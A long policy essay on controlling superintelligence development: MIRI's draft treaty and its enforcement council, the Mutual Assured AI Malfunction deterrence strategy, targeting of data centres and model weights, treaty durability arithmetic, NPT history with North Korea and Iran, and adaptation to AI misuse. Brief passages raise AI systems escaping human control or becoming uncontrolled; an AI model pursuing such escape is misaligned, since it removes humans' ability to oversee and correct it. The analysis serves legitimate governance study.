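Under the draft, any unauthorised AI development that breaks its training limits is presumed to be aimed at superintelligence, even in a country that never agreed to those limits. An attacker would not have to prove that intent. Scher and colleagues justify such attacks under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which protects the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack, and many governments would reject the argument. Israel also claimed self-defence after bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the bombing.

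### Who decides, and who judges the judges

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement. A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then call an inspection, and the accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. The whole process could take a week or two. By comparison, after finding Iran non-compliant in June 2025, the IAEA's Board took almost fifteen months to report that finding to the Security Council.

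The procedure is fast because only two governments, the United States and China, have to agree. But the Council takes all its active decisions by consensus, so either government could block an inspection of its own sites, a finding against itself and any penalty. Either could also veto action in the UN Security Council.

The draft gets around this by letting any member take Protective Actions on its own judgement. But the Council reviews these actions only afterwards, and the same problem arises in that review. If China bombed an American data centre on weak evidence, the Council could not find against China without China's consent.

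Members also promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression, and not to retaliate. A small country might have to accept an attack, but a nuclear power whose data centres had just been bombed would probably deny that the attack was measured, and nobody could make it keep its promise. To enforce limits on the two leading states, the draft therefore ultimately relies on each one's threat to sabotage the other.

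### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a strategy based on that threat. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

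The clearest trigger for enforcement is what Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors. Their paper, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argues that this could turn a lead of a few months into permanent dominance, or produce a system that nobody controls. Either outcome would endanger other countries.

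The threatened response starts small and can escalate. A rival might begin with covert interference, move to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, and eventually threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting small gives the other side a chance to back down.

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that it can work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged the project, because a government that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back.

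"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the situation between the leading AI powers. Frontier data centres are large, hot and hard to bury, and a few suppliers make the hardware. Many AI companies have poor security, and a company that tried to protect everything would fall behind. Spy agencies and military cyber units already routinely look for weaknesses in rival countries' technology.

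Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, finds it unclear whether mutual sabotage is a prediction or a recommendation. There is little direct evidence for it as a prediction. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI asked why nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage against AI projects, beyond export controls. Governments may not have thought superintelligence was close, or some sabotage may have stayed secret. Choussat points out that nobody knows how practical it is for countries to sabotage each other's AI projects. This makes it hard to predict what governments will do once they take superintelligence seriously, and it leaves middle powers unsure of their military options.

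Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have a separate plan for terrorists, who have no large data centre to threaten and may not care about retaliation. Governments would track AI chips, protect model weights from theft and require safeguards in the models. This is nonproliferation in the ordinary sense, and the United States and China could cooperate on it while still threatening each other's biggest projects.

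### Knowing when to attack

MIRI's main objection to MAIM is that its trigger comes too late and is too hard to see. By the time AI systems do all the research, superintelligence may be very close. Companies also hand over research to AI gradually, so a government could move towards full automation in small steps, none of which would seem to justify a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between full automation and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals, for example, have suggested they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

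Vagueness is less of a problem in a threat meant to deter attacks on the power grid, because such an attack is plainly hostile. But leading companies are openly trying to automate AI research, and governments want them to succeed. A vague threat against automating that research would leave a rival guessing which part of its normal work could get it bombed.

Spies may also misread what they find. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025, partly because better algorithms had reduced the hardware it needed. American analysts might also make the opposite mistake, seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud computing service and taking it for a race to superintelligence.

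High stakes make a government more likely to attack a rival's AI project that would not have won. Suppose a government expects a loss of 100 if its rival wins, and a loss of 20, including from retaliation, if it launches an attack that is sure to succeed. It does better to attack once it puts the rival's chance of winning above 20%. If its estimates are accurate, four out of five attacks launched at that threshold will hit projects that would not have won. If it expects a loss of 500 from defeat instead, the threshold falls to 4%, and a rival that knows this has a reason to strike first.

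*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* claims that MAIM never reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. That is too strong, because any game with finitely many players and choices has at least one such equilibrium. But in that equilibrium, each side may sometimes race and sometimes attack, which few people would call stable.

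Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are probably right about where the danger comes from. Their proposal also includes talks about triggers, gradual escalation and inspections, which would make mistakes less likely. But MIRI notes that this remedy is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, while governments need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

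One option is to limit something outsiders can already see. MIRI recommended drawing the line at chip production or large concentrations of computing power, and its later draft treaty does roughly that. Such a limit is easier to monitor, but it would stop much useful work as well as dangerous work.

### Would sabotage deter a determined rival?

Even a clear trigger might not deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses the same thing whether it stops its own project or has it sabotaged. In the deterrence condition from the nuclear cases, S, the loss from punishment beyond the lost gain, is therefore zero.

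The state would still waste whatever it had spent. Let G be the value of success, k the cost of trying and x the chance that sabotage stops the project. Going ahead is worth (1 − x)G − k, so the state gives up only if:

x > 1 − k / G

With G = 100 and k = 5, rivals would have to stop more than 95% of attempts. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state facing sabotage would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project. If that raised k to 20, stopping 80% would be enough, although better protection would also make attempts harder to stop.

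MIRI doubts that sabotage could effectively enforce limits on AI against a state that refuses them. Stuxnet missed most of the centrifuges at Natanz, and AI hardware is spread across sites with different equipment and operators. MIRI describes war games about superintelligence in which the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. There were only a handful of these exercises, and the results depended on what the organisers assumed about sabotage. Still, sabotage may only be able to delay AI development unless it is part of a much wider attack.

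To deter a state that could live with delay, rivals would have to raise S by threatening things it valued more than the project, such as its economy or armed forces. Between nuclear powers, that would risk a much larger war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the goal is only to preserve stability for some years, until governments can agree on better verification. They add that a state that rejected talks and inspections would have shown its intentions. Such a rejection might help justify a response, but it would not make a nuclear-armed state safer to attack.

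Some RAND researchers would move away from sabotage altogether. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough that nobody would gain much by attacking it. MAIM, by contrast, works only while projects remain easy to disrupt. The MAIM proposal even favours building data centres away from cities, so that rivals could hit them without killing many civilians. Resilience would reduce the pressure to strike first, but it would also protect a country that had decided to break an agreed limit.

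### Centrifuges, data centres and model files as targets

What an attack can achieve depends heavily on its target.

| Target | How visible it is | How long rebuilding takes | Can copies be recalled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge hall | Can fit in an ordinary building or inside a mountain | Iran replaced the centrifuges lost to Stuxnet, but inspectors saw no repairs 16 months after the 2025 strikes | Uranium cannot be copied, though centrifuge designs can |
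| Large data centre | Satellites and power companies can find it | Months if chips are available, years if they are not | Chips cannot be copied, but models trained on them can |
| Stolen model file | Practically invisible | Hours, from any spare copy | No |

A data centre is easier to find than a centrifuge hall, but destroying it may achieve less. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI said it had set up a cluster of 100,000 AI chips in 122 days. A state with its own chip factories could replace a bombed cluster quickly, while one that relied on imports might be unable to replace it at all. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments also dismantled the world's AI chips and chip industry, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They decided against this because existing chips are so useful.

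An attack on a developer's chips also delays training less if it comes late in the run, because developers regularly save copies of the model and can store them elsewhere. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10,000 H100 chips would need 116 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Suppose rivals destroyed them on day 100, but the developer had a recent copy and 1,000 hidden chips. The hidden chips could finish the last 16 days of work in about 160 days, compared with 3.2 years if they had to start from nothing.

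Once the model is finished, the data centre that made it is no longer the only target that matters, because the weights can be copied quickly. Kimi K3's weights, at 1.56 terabytes, would take about three and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. An attacker could not know that it had destroyed every copy, but it could still target the chips needed to run the model on a large scale. Enforcement against a stolen model would therefore depend on chips again, and it becomes harder as equally capable models get smaller.

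### Weak states and nuclear-armed rivals

A coalition that included the United States and China could probably stop a non-nuclear state with few chips and no chip industry from breaking the limits. That state would need years to train a large model on smuggled hardware, which would leave time for spies to find the project and for sanctions to work. If sanctions failed, the coalition could destroy the chips, and the state would struggle to replace them. This approach depends on dangerous AI needing large clusters, because small ones could be too hard to find and destroy.

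North Korea is weak in chips but has nuclear weapons. The coalition could cut off its supplies and try to disrupt its projects covertly, but bombing a data centre there would risk nuclear war. A country protected by a nuclear power might be nearly as dangerous to attack.

The United States and China are the hardest cases, and history gives little reason to expect either to use force against the other's AI projects. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test, but decided against it. In 1969, when China had only a small arsenal, a Soviet diplomat asked how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union also held back. China now has hundreds of warheads, so an American attack on its data centres would be far riskier.

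Great powers have often gone unpunished for breaking arms limits. NIPP (2026), a think tank, compares China to Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and expects it to cheat on an AI deal. When Germany announced its rearmament in March 1935, Britain responded three months later with a naval agreement that accepted part of it. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the 1987 missile treaty and withdrew from the treaty in 2019, which freed both countries to build the banned missiles.

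If the United States or China cheated on an AI agreement, the other would probably respond by leaving the agreement and racing to build superintelligence. That threat could deter a country that expected to be caught early and feared a race, but not one that was already close to superintelligence. A control meant to bind both countries would therefore depend mainly on each one's own reasons to comply, even if the two together could force most other countries to obey.

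Scher and colleagues suggest several ways to give each side a better option than bombing, though their draft does not require them. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's monitored clusters. Chips could instead need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Governments could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement.

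These arrangements would make enforcement quicker and less violent, but they could also help a cheater. A government with a hidden cluster could switch off its rival's declared clusters and keep developing AI alone. Requiring regular approvals to keep chips running would avoid some of that danger, because the chips would stop gradually, with warning to all sides. Data centres in a third country would be safe only if that country could resist pressure from the United States or China.

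Military computers would be especially hard to include. The draft already allows less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites, and neither government is likely to let its main rival turn off machines that its armed forces rely on. A government planning to cheat would have good reason to use those machines.

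## Keeping a control in force for decades

A permanent control has to survive every year, and a single bad one can end it. Suppose a control has a probability h of collapsing in any given year. If h never changes, the chance that the control lasts T years is:

(1 − h)^T

If a control's annual chance of failure, h, stays at 1%, it has about a 60% chance of lasting 50 years and a 37% chance of lasting 100. At 2%, the figures are about 36% and 13%. For a 90% chance of lasting 50 years, governments would need to keep h at about 0.2%.

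The NPT has been in force for 56 years, which is evidence against high values of h but doesn't show that h is low. A treaty with a 2% yearly chance of collapse would last that long about 32% of the time, and one with a 5% chance, 6% of the time.

The NPT also survived the loss of a member, but a control on superintelligence might not survive losing a member that could build it. If five members had that ability, each had a 1% chance of leaving every year, and any departure ended the control, then h, the annual chance of failure, would be about 5%. The control would have an 8% chance of lasting 50 years.

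### Why the yearly risk changes

New technology can raise h by making a dangerous capability affordable to more actors. A change of government can end an agreement that was working, as when President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

A state that grows more powerful has a reason to reject terms it accepted earlier. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a limit on battleship tonnage that was three fifths of the limit for Britain or the United States. By 1934 it wanted equality, and that December it gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal.

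Memory of the danger may also fade. In 2025 Japan counted fewer than 100,000 living survivors of the atomic bombings, and their average age was over 86. Nobody knows how much fading memory affects governments' commitment to the NPT, but fear of nuclear war helped produce the agreements of the 1960s.

If these pressures grow, most of the risk comes late. Suppose the annual chance of failure, h, starts at 0.5% and doubles every 20 years. The control then has a 74% chance of lasting 40 years but only a 22% chance of lasting 80.

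### Rigid treaties, exits and end dates

Governments rarely make permanent commitments without a way out. In a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty series, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos found that 70% let members withdraw and 19% had an escape clause, which lets a member set aside an obligation without leaving (*Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, 2016). Only 13 agreements had neither an exit nor an end date. Her *(Re)discovering the continent* reports that over 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones had end dates.

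Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that an end date can make a promise more believable when nobody can predict who will gain from an agreement. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement set export quotas to support the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many fast-growing African producers wanted flexibility. They could all accept a division that would last only a few years. Members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. Cooperation continued for about 25 years through a series of short agreements.

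Koremenos adds that a permanent treaty may require very little of its members. The United States has ratified human rights treaties of indefinite duration that are too vague to require much change in its behaviour.

End dates bring their own risk, because every renewal can fail. A control with ten-year terms and a 90% chance of renewal each time would have a 66% chance of reaching its fiftieth year, even if nothing went wrong between renewals. Coffee producers could recover from a failed negotiation by trying again the next year, but if a limit on superintelligence lapsed for a year, somebody might finish building one, and no later agreement could undo that. Koremenos's case for flexibility is therefore stronger for the terms of a control, such as who pays for it and who gets which benefits, than for the ban itself.

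### How the NPT got its exit and its 25-year term

The first American and Soviet drafts of the NPT had no end date. Several American allies objected. Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* quotes Italy's representative, Roberto Caracciolo, who warned against imprisoning future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst. Italy proposed a renewable term, with countries free to leave at the end of it if they gave six months' notice. West Germany preferred a term of five to ten years. The Soviet Union refused to make leaving so easy, and the two superpowers settled on 25 years, about as long as the nuclear era had lasted by then.

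According to Nielsen and Simpson (2004), Italy and West Germany worried that NATO might dissolve and wanted to keep open the option of a European nuclear force. The treaty's drafters wrote both the 25-year term and the right to withdraw with these two countries particularly in mind.

The NPT took its withdrawal terms from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground. That treaty had unlimited duration, as Hansard's *HC Deb 25 July 1963 vol 681 c1962* (1963) records, but it allowed members to withdraw. Britain and the United States wanted to list specific grounds for leaving, such as a test by a country outside the treaty. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted general wording that would not hint at China, which was expected to test soon.

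Two of the NPT's negotiators tell this history in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005). They point out that the NPT added requirements that a departing member notify the Security Council as well as the other members, and state which extraordinary events have forced it to leave. Bunn and Timerbaev conclude that the Council may judge those reasons and act if the departure threatens peace. At the 2005 review conference, however, the United States maintained that members had a sovereign right to leave, apparently for any reason.

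Under either reading, the clause cannot keep a determined state in the treaty, but it gives other governments three months to bargain, apply pressure or prepare.

### The 1995 extension

The conference that Article X required met in New York from 17 April to 12 May 1995. By then the European allies had stopped objecting to a permanent treaty. Onderco attributes this partly to American military help and protection, and partly to a growing view in Europe that nuclear weapons were undesirable. Their change of mind is good evidence that h can fall as well as rise.

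The opposition now came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries that thought the nuclear-weapon states had done too little to disarm. Critics proposed three alternatives. Under a "red-light" extension, the treaty would run in fixed periods, each starting automatically unless a majority voted to stop. Under a "green-light" extension, each new period would need a majority in favour. A conditional extension would depend on progress towards disarmament.

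A simple majority could have made the treaty permanent, but supporters of permanence wanted as many states as possible to agree. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, describes a series of concessions just before the conference. Britain announced on 4 April that it would withdraw its free-fall nuclear bombs by the end of 1998. Two days later, Britain and France dropped their demand that a planned test ban exempt safety tests. The nuclear-weapon states also gave new assurances about not using nuclear weapons against states without them.

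The members extended the NPT indefinitely without a vote, as part of what *Russian–American Cooperation on NPT Extension* (Selezneva, 2025) calls a "package deal". The package included a stronger review process, disarmament goals and a resolution on the Middle East. Much of what the non-nuclear states got in return for giving up their leverage was promises. The package called for a test ban treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force.

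If the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had been given a "green-light" extension in 1995, requiring a vote to renew it after each fixed term, the non-nuclear states would have kept their leverage, but the treaty might have lapsed. With another 25-year term, the next vote would have been due in 2020, between the 2015 and 2022 review conferences, which both ended without agreement.

### North Korea's exit

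North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985. It should have concluded a safeguards agreement within 18 months, but it delayed until 1992 and linked the agreement to the removal of American nuclear weapons from South Korea. The United States had about 100 there and announced in 1991 that it was withdrawing them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of U.S.-North Korean Nuclear and Missile Diplomacy, 1985-2022*.

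In May 1992 North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said came from damaged fuel rods. IAEA inspectors found that the plutonium did not match the waste, which suggested North Korea had more than it had declared. In February 1993 they demanded access to two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It objected to an American and South Korean military exercise and accused the inspectors of bias.

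The Security Council responded on 11 May by inviting North Korea to meet its obligations. Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Pakistan abstained, according to the United Nations. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, after talks in which the United States gave assurances against the use of force.

The dispute escalated again in May 1994, when North Korea unloaded its reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct how much plutonium it had made. Former President Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June and defused the crisis. In the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium plants. The United States promised to arrange for two reactors less suited to making bomb material, and to supply fuel oil until they were running.

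The freeze lasted eight years, but the reactors fell far behind schedule. The framework's target date for completing the first was 2003, but builders did not pour its first concrete until August 2002. That October, the United States said North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment programme. The consortium building the reactors stopped the oil deliveries, and by the end of December North Korea had restarted the programme it had frozen and expelled the inspectors.

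On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It claimed that 89 days of notice had already run in 1993, so it owed only one more. Bunn and Timerbaev reject its reasons for withdrawing, because a routine exercise ten years earlier was neither extraordinary nor related to nuclear proliferation. The dispute over notice soon mattered less, because three months passed anyway. IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records that the Security Council discussed the matter on 9 April 2003, just as that period was running out, and expressed "concern".

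North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions five days later. Talks still led North Korea to shut down five plants at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, in July 2007, but it ended all cooperation with the IAEA in April 2009 and tested another weapon that year.

Neither sanctions nor force had much chance of reversing this. In 1993, China would not agree to make North Korea stay in the treaty, and in 2003 both China and Russia insisted on negotiations. Sanctions came only after the first test, when they could punish North Korea but no longer keep it from having a bomb. The United States could not threaten to withdraw its protection, as it could with South Korea and Taiwan, because it did not protect North Korea. North Korea depended mainly on China, which did not want the North Korean government to collapse. North Korean artillery could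 hit Seoul during this whole period, and after 2006 an attacker also had to consider nuclear retaliation.

North Korea's position has strengthened over time. It signed a mutual defence treaty with Russia in 2024. In August 2026 President Trump said it had 57 nuclear weapons, while South Korea estimated 80 to 120, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Kim’s sister says only ‘idiots’ think N Korea to give up nukes* (2026). CNA's *IAEA members raise 'concern' over North Korea nuclear expansion* (2026) reports that the IAEA has identified another enrichment plant at Yongbyon. In September, North Korea's foreign ministry called the country's nuclear status irreversible.

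### Iran's withdrawal bills

Iran could become the second country to withdraw from the NPT under Article X. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026. Eleven days later, Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported that a withdrawal bill had reached the parliament's leadership. On 12 November, the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, urged the government to consider leaving, according to the Russian newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda.

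Iran's parliament is still waiting for a state-level decision on withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. The foreign ministry said on 23 November that Iran had not decided to withdraw. According to the Russian agency Sputnik, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's national security council, has said that Iran might do so if military action against it resumed.

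In a more cautious statement, the latest so far, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said in Doha on 5 December that Iran remained a member and was not considering withdrawal. But he added that membership had not protected Iran's nuclear programme, and called a change of nuclear doctrine a legitimate question (ABC Color's *Araqchí afirma que "existe un debate" en Irán* (2026)).

Iran may get more from threatening to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty than from leaving it. Withdrawal would end the IAEA's legal right to inspect and could provoke another attack, and Russia, one of Iran's few defenders on the UN Security Council, opposes it. If Iran did give notice, the three-month notice period might be too long for other governments to wait, because if Iran still has its uranium enriched to 60% and a working enrichment plant, it could make the metal parts of a bomb well before the period ended.

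### New START and the 2015 Iran deal

Two later nuclear agreements had fixed end dates. New START, which entered into force in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Its term was ten years, with one possible extension of five, which the two countries used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so the treaty was no longer working properly when it expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in place.

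Under the 2015 Iran deal, limits on the number of centrifuges were to last ten years, and limits on enrichment levels and uranium stocks fifteen. Critics said this only postponed an Iranian bomb, while supporters doubted that Iran would have accepted permanent limits. The end dates were never really tested, because the United States left the deal after three years.

The power to restore UN sanctions on Iran through snapback would have lapsed in October 2025, which gave France, Germany and Britain a reason to use it that August. An expiry date can therefore prompt governments to act as well as release them from their obligations.

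### Does anyone want a permanent AI control?

The MIRI draft is meant to halt the development of superintelligence only until it can proceed without catastrophic risks, which Scher and colleagues say could take decades. Most importantly, researchers would first have to solve the critical problems of alignment, which means making AI systems reliably act as people intend. Scher and colleagues also cite a statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it.

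These conditions have no agreed test. Scientists disagree about how dangerous AI is now, and might still disagree after a real solution. The draft's Executive Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could probably prolong the halt by refusing to agree to end it.

A limit that has to outlast only one problem faces much better odds than a permanent one. Suppose researchers have a chance s of solving the problem each year, and the control has a chance h of collapsing. The chance that the solution comes first is roughly:

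s / (s + h)

If a control has a 2% chance of failing each year and safety research has a 5% chance of succeeding each year, the chance that the research succeeds before the control fails is 71%. The same control has a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. If the research has only a 1% chance of succeeding each year, the 71% falls to 33%. The case for a temporary halt therefore depends on safety research being productive during the halt. The draft would let researchers study existing models but not experiment on more capable ones, where harder problems might first appear.

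Some supporters of a halt want to use the time to enhance human intelligence, so that people have a better chance of solving alignment. Others would hand the problem to AI systems that people had learned to trust, perhaps after a decade.

Solving alignment would not remove every reason for a control, because a terrorist could still misuse a powerful model or build one without the safety measures, and by then the hardware might be cheap. Choussat's proposal for a US-Chinese monopoly comes closer to a permanent control because its purpose includes keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. That danger would end only if defences became good enough.

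### When the enforcer becomes the danger

A control can also last too long. A government that used its monitoring powers against opponents could keep those powers by insisting that the danger had not passed. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some authoritarian risk, though they think the present course creates more.

The risk that an oppressive government takes over a control adds to the risk that the control collapses. If each had an independent 1% chance of happening every year, the control would have only a 37% chance of avoiding both for 50 years. The chance of abuse might also rise over time, because inspectors would have to watch more people as the technology became cheaper.

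Many safeguards against one of these dangers make the other worse. Easy exits and regular renewals help members escape an abusive enforcer, but they also help a state that wants to build the forbidden technology. One compromise would be for the ban to continue unless members voted to end it, as in a red-light extension, while the most intrusive enforcement powers would lapse unless members voted to renew them. Members could then let those powers lapse without abandoning the ban, though this would weaken it.

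Voting rules restrain an enforcer only while other countries can resist it. Under the MIRI draft, nobody would have superintelligence, so members could still withhold chips, expel inspectors or leave. If the US and China were the enforcers and only they had superintelligence, the other members might be unable to make them obey a vote to end the arrangement.

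## Short-term limits combined with adaptation

Some researchers who take AI misuse seriously think permanent controls are the wrong response. They would accept that dangerous capabilities will spread, delay the spread a little, and use the time to strengthen society's defenses.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly foresee that AI will soon have some dangerous ability, and it ends when the ability is widely available. It therefore consists of any useful warning before the ability appears, F, plus the head start afterwards, L. Defences that take a time D to build will be ready if:

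D ≤ F + L

Toner proposes lengthening both parts of the buffer. Limited restrictions can raise L, for example when companies keep their newest models private and comparable open models follow months later. Better forecasting can raise F. AI companies already run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task such as making a biological weapon. In response to the March 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, Toner judged that there was already clear warning of models that help novices make known pathogens, so the buffer for that threat had begun.

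Governments could use the time gained from short-term limits to help power and water companies improve their security, or to plan how an economy would recover from a large cyberattack. Against biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and fund vaccines that work against many viruses at once. Toner offers these ideas, many of which need no AI, as sketches and does not claim expertise in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

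Toner doesn't promise that this will work. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, Toner writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Somebody might also find a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would reduce L to zero.

The argument is also limited to misuse. People have a lot of experience adapting to criminals with better tools, but none adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Toner is much less hopeful that adaptation would help if AI systems escaped human control.

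### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Toner's list doesn't give a systematic way to look for defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) breaks the path to harm into five stages. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Controls on AI act on the first two stages. Adaptation acts on the other three, taking as given what AI can do and who has it.

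Bernardi and colleagues apply this to terrorists who use AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid:

- **Avoidance** makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt. Governments can agree to pursue cyberterrorists across borders and get better at spotting intruders.
- **Defence** makes an attempt less likely to succeed. Companies can use AI to find and fix flaws in their software, and share warnings with each other.
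- **Remedy** limits the damage from a success. Hospitals can install backup power, and cities can practise restarting the grid.

The effects of the three kinds of measure multiply. Expected yearly damage is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from a success. With 40 attempts, a 10% chance and $500 million per success, it is $2 billion a year. Halving all three factors cuts it to $250 million, one-eighth of the original. The effect of combining partial measures is encouraging for harms a society can pay for and repair, but the calculation is of little use for a harm so large that one success would be intolerable.

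Bernardi and colleagues don't claim that any of these measures would work well, and they see several obstacles. Many organisations would have to understand the threat, have the money and staff to respond, and sometimes coordinate across borders. Responses can also be slow. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

### The cost of extraordinary measures

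In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should prefer adaptation, which they call resilience, to nonproliferation controls because the controls have such serious drawbacks.

Under one definition, a government measure is extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of harms that have not happened yet, puts the burden on someone other than the wrongdoer, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A presidential order banning the release of open-weight models would do all three. Such a measure can be justified, but it needs a stronger case, especially if a less restrictive measure would also reduce the danger.

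Kapoor and Narayanan accept mild restrictions, including some export controls on chips and voluntary testing before release, but expect these to delay proliferation by only a few months. A government determined to stop it would have to go further, restricting open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They also consider nonproliferation brittle, because a single discovery that made training much cheaper could make it fail, and a society that had relied on it would have few other defences.

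They contrast this with the nuclear regime, which they say did not need rebuilding every few years. That slightly overstates the regime's stability, since suppliers and inspectors kept revising their rules. But those revisions closed gaps in the rules for a fairly stable technology, while AI controls would also have to keep up with falling costs.

The main precedent Kapoor and Narayanan cite is software security. For years, programs called fuzzers, which feed software large numbers of unusual inputs, have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, and defenders made them part of routine testing. The precedent is limited because fuzzers generally leave an expert to turn the flaws into working attacks, whereas newer AI models can do much of that work too. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that early internet worms gave attackers the advantage for a while, when 15-year-olds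 could take down leading shopping sites.

They acknowledge that governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and schools to act together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. This is a problem for their own proposal, because a government that cannot get hospitals to update their computers may still be able to delay a model's release by six months. The measure they like less could therefore be the one that governments adopt.

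### Can defenders fix their software in time?

Hacking is the best-measured threat. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open model six to seven months behind closed ones in October 2026. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders who can use the closed models to prepare. Afterwards, attackers get similar abilities for less money. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model that got about as far.

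Verizon, an American telecoms company, publishes a yearly study of security breaches. The 2026 edition covers more than 13,000 organisations. It found that the median time to fully fix a flaw on the US government's list of those attackers already exploit was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, according to CyberScoop. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so AI does not explain the slowdown. Organisations often have to test a fix first, in case it crashes their systems, and then switch machines off to install it, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains.

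The lag is thus more than four times the median fixing time, which sounds comfortable. But the 43 days cover only the last step. Defenders first have to find the flaw and write a fix. Suppose this takes 120 days of a 183-day lag, leaving 63. If half of the remaining machines get the fix every 43 days, the share still exposed after t days is:

2^(−t/43)

After 63 days, 36% of machines would still be exposed. Three more months of delay would reduce that share to about 8%. Cutting the median repair time to 11 days would reduce it to 2% within the original 63 days. A modest delay is therefore worth having, but faster repairs would help more.

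The real share would probably be worse, because some organisations never install the fix. Organisations in the Verizon study fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws, down from 38%. The 43-day median presumably covers only the fixed flaws, since a median can't be calculated when more than half of the flaws have no fixing time.

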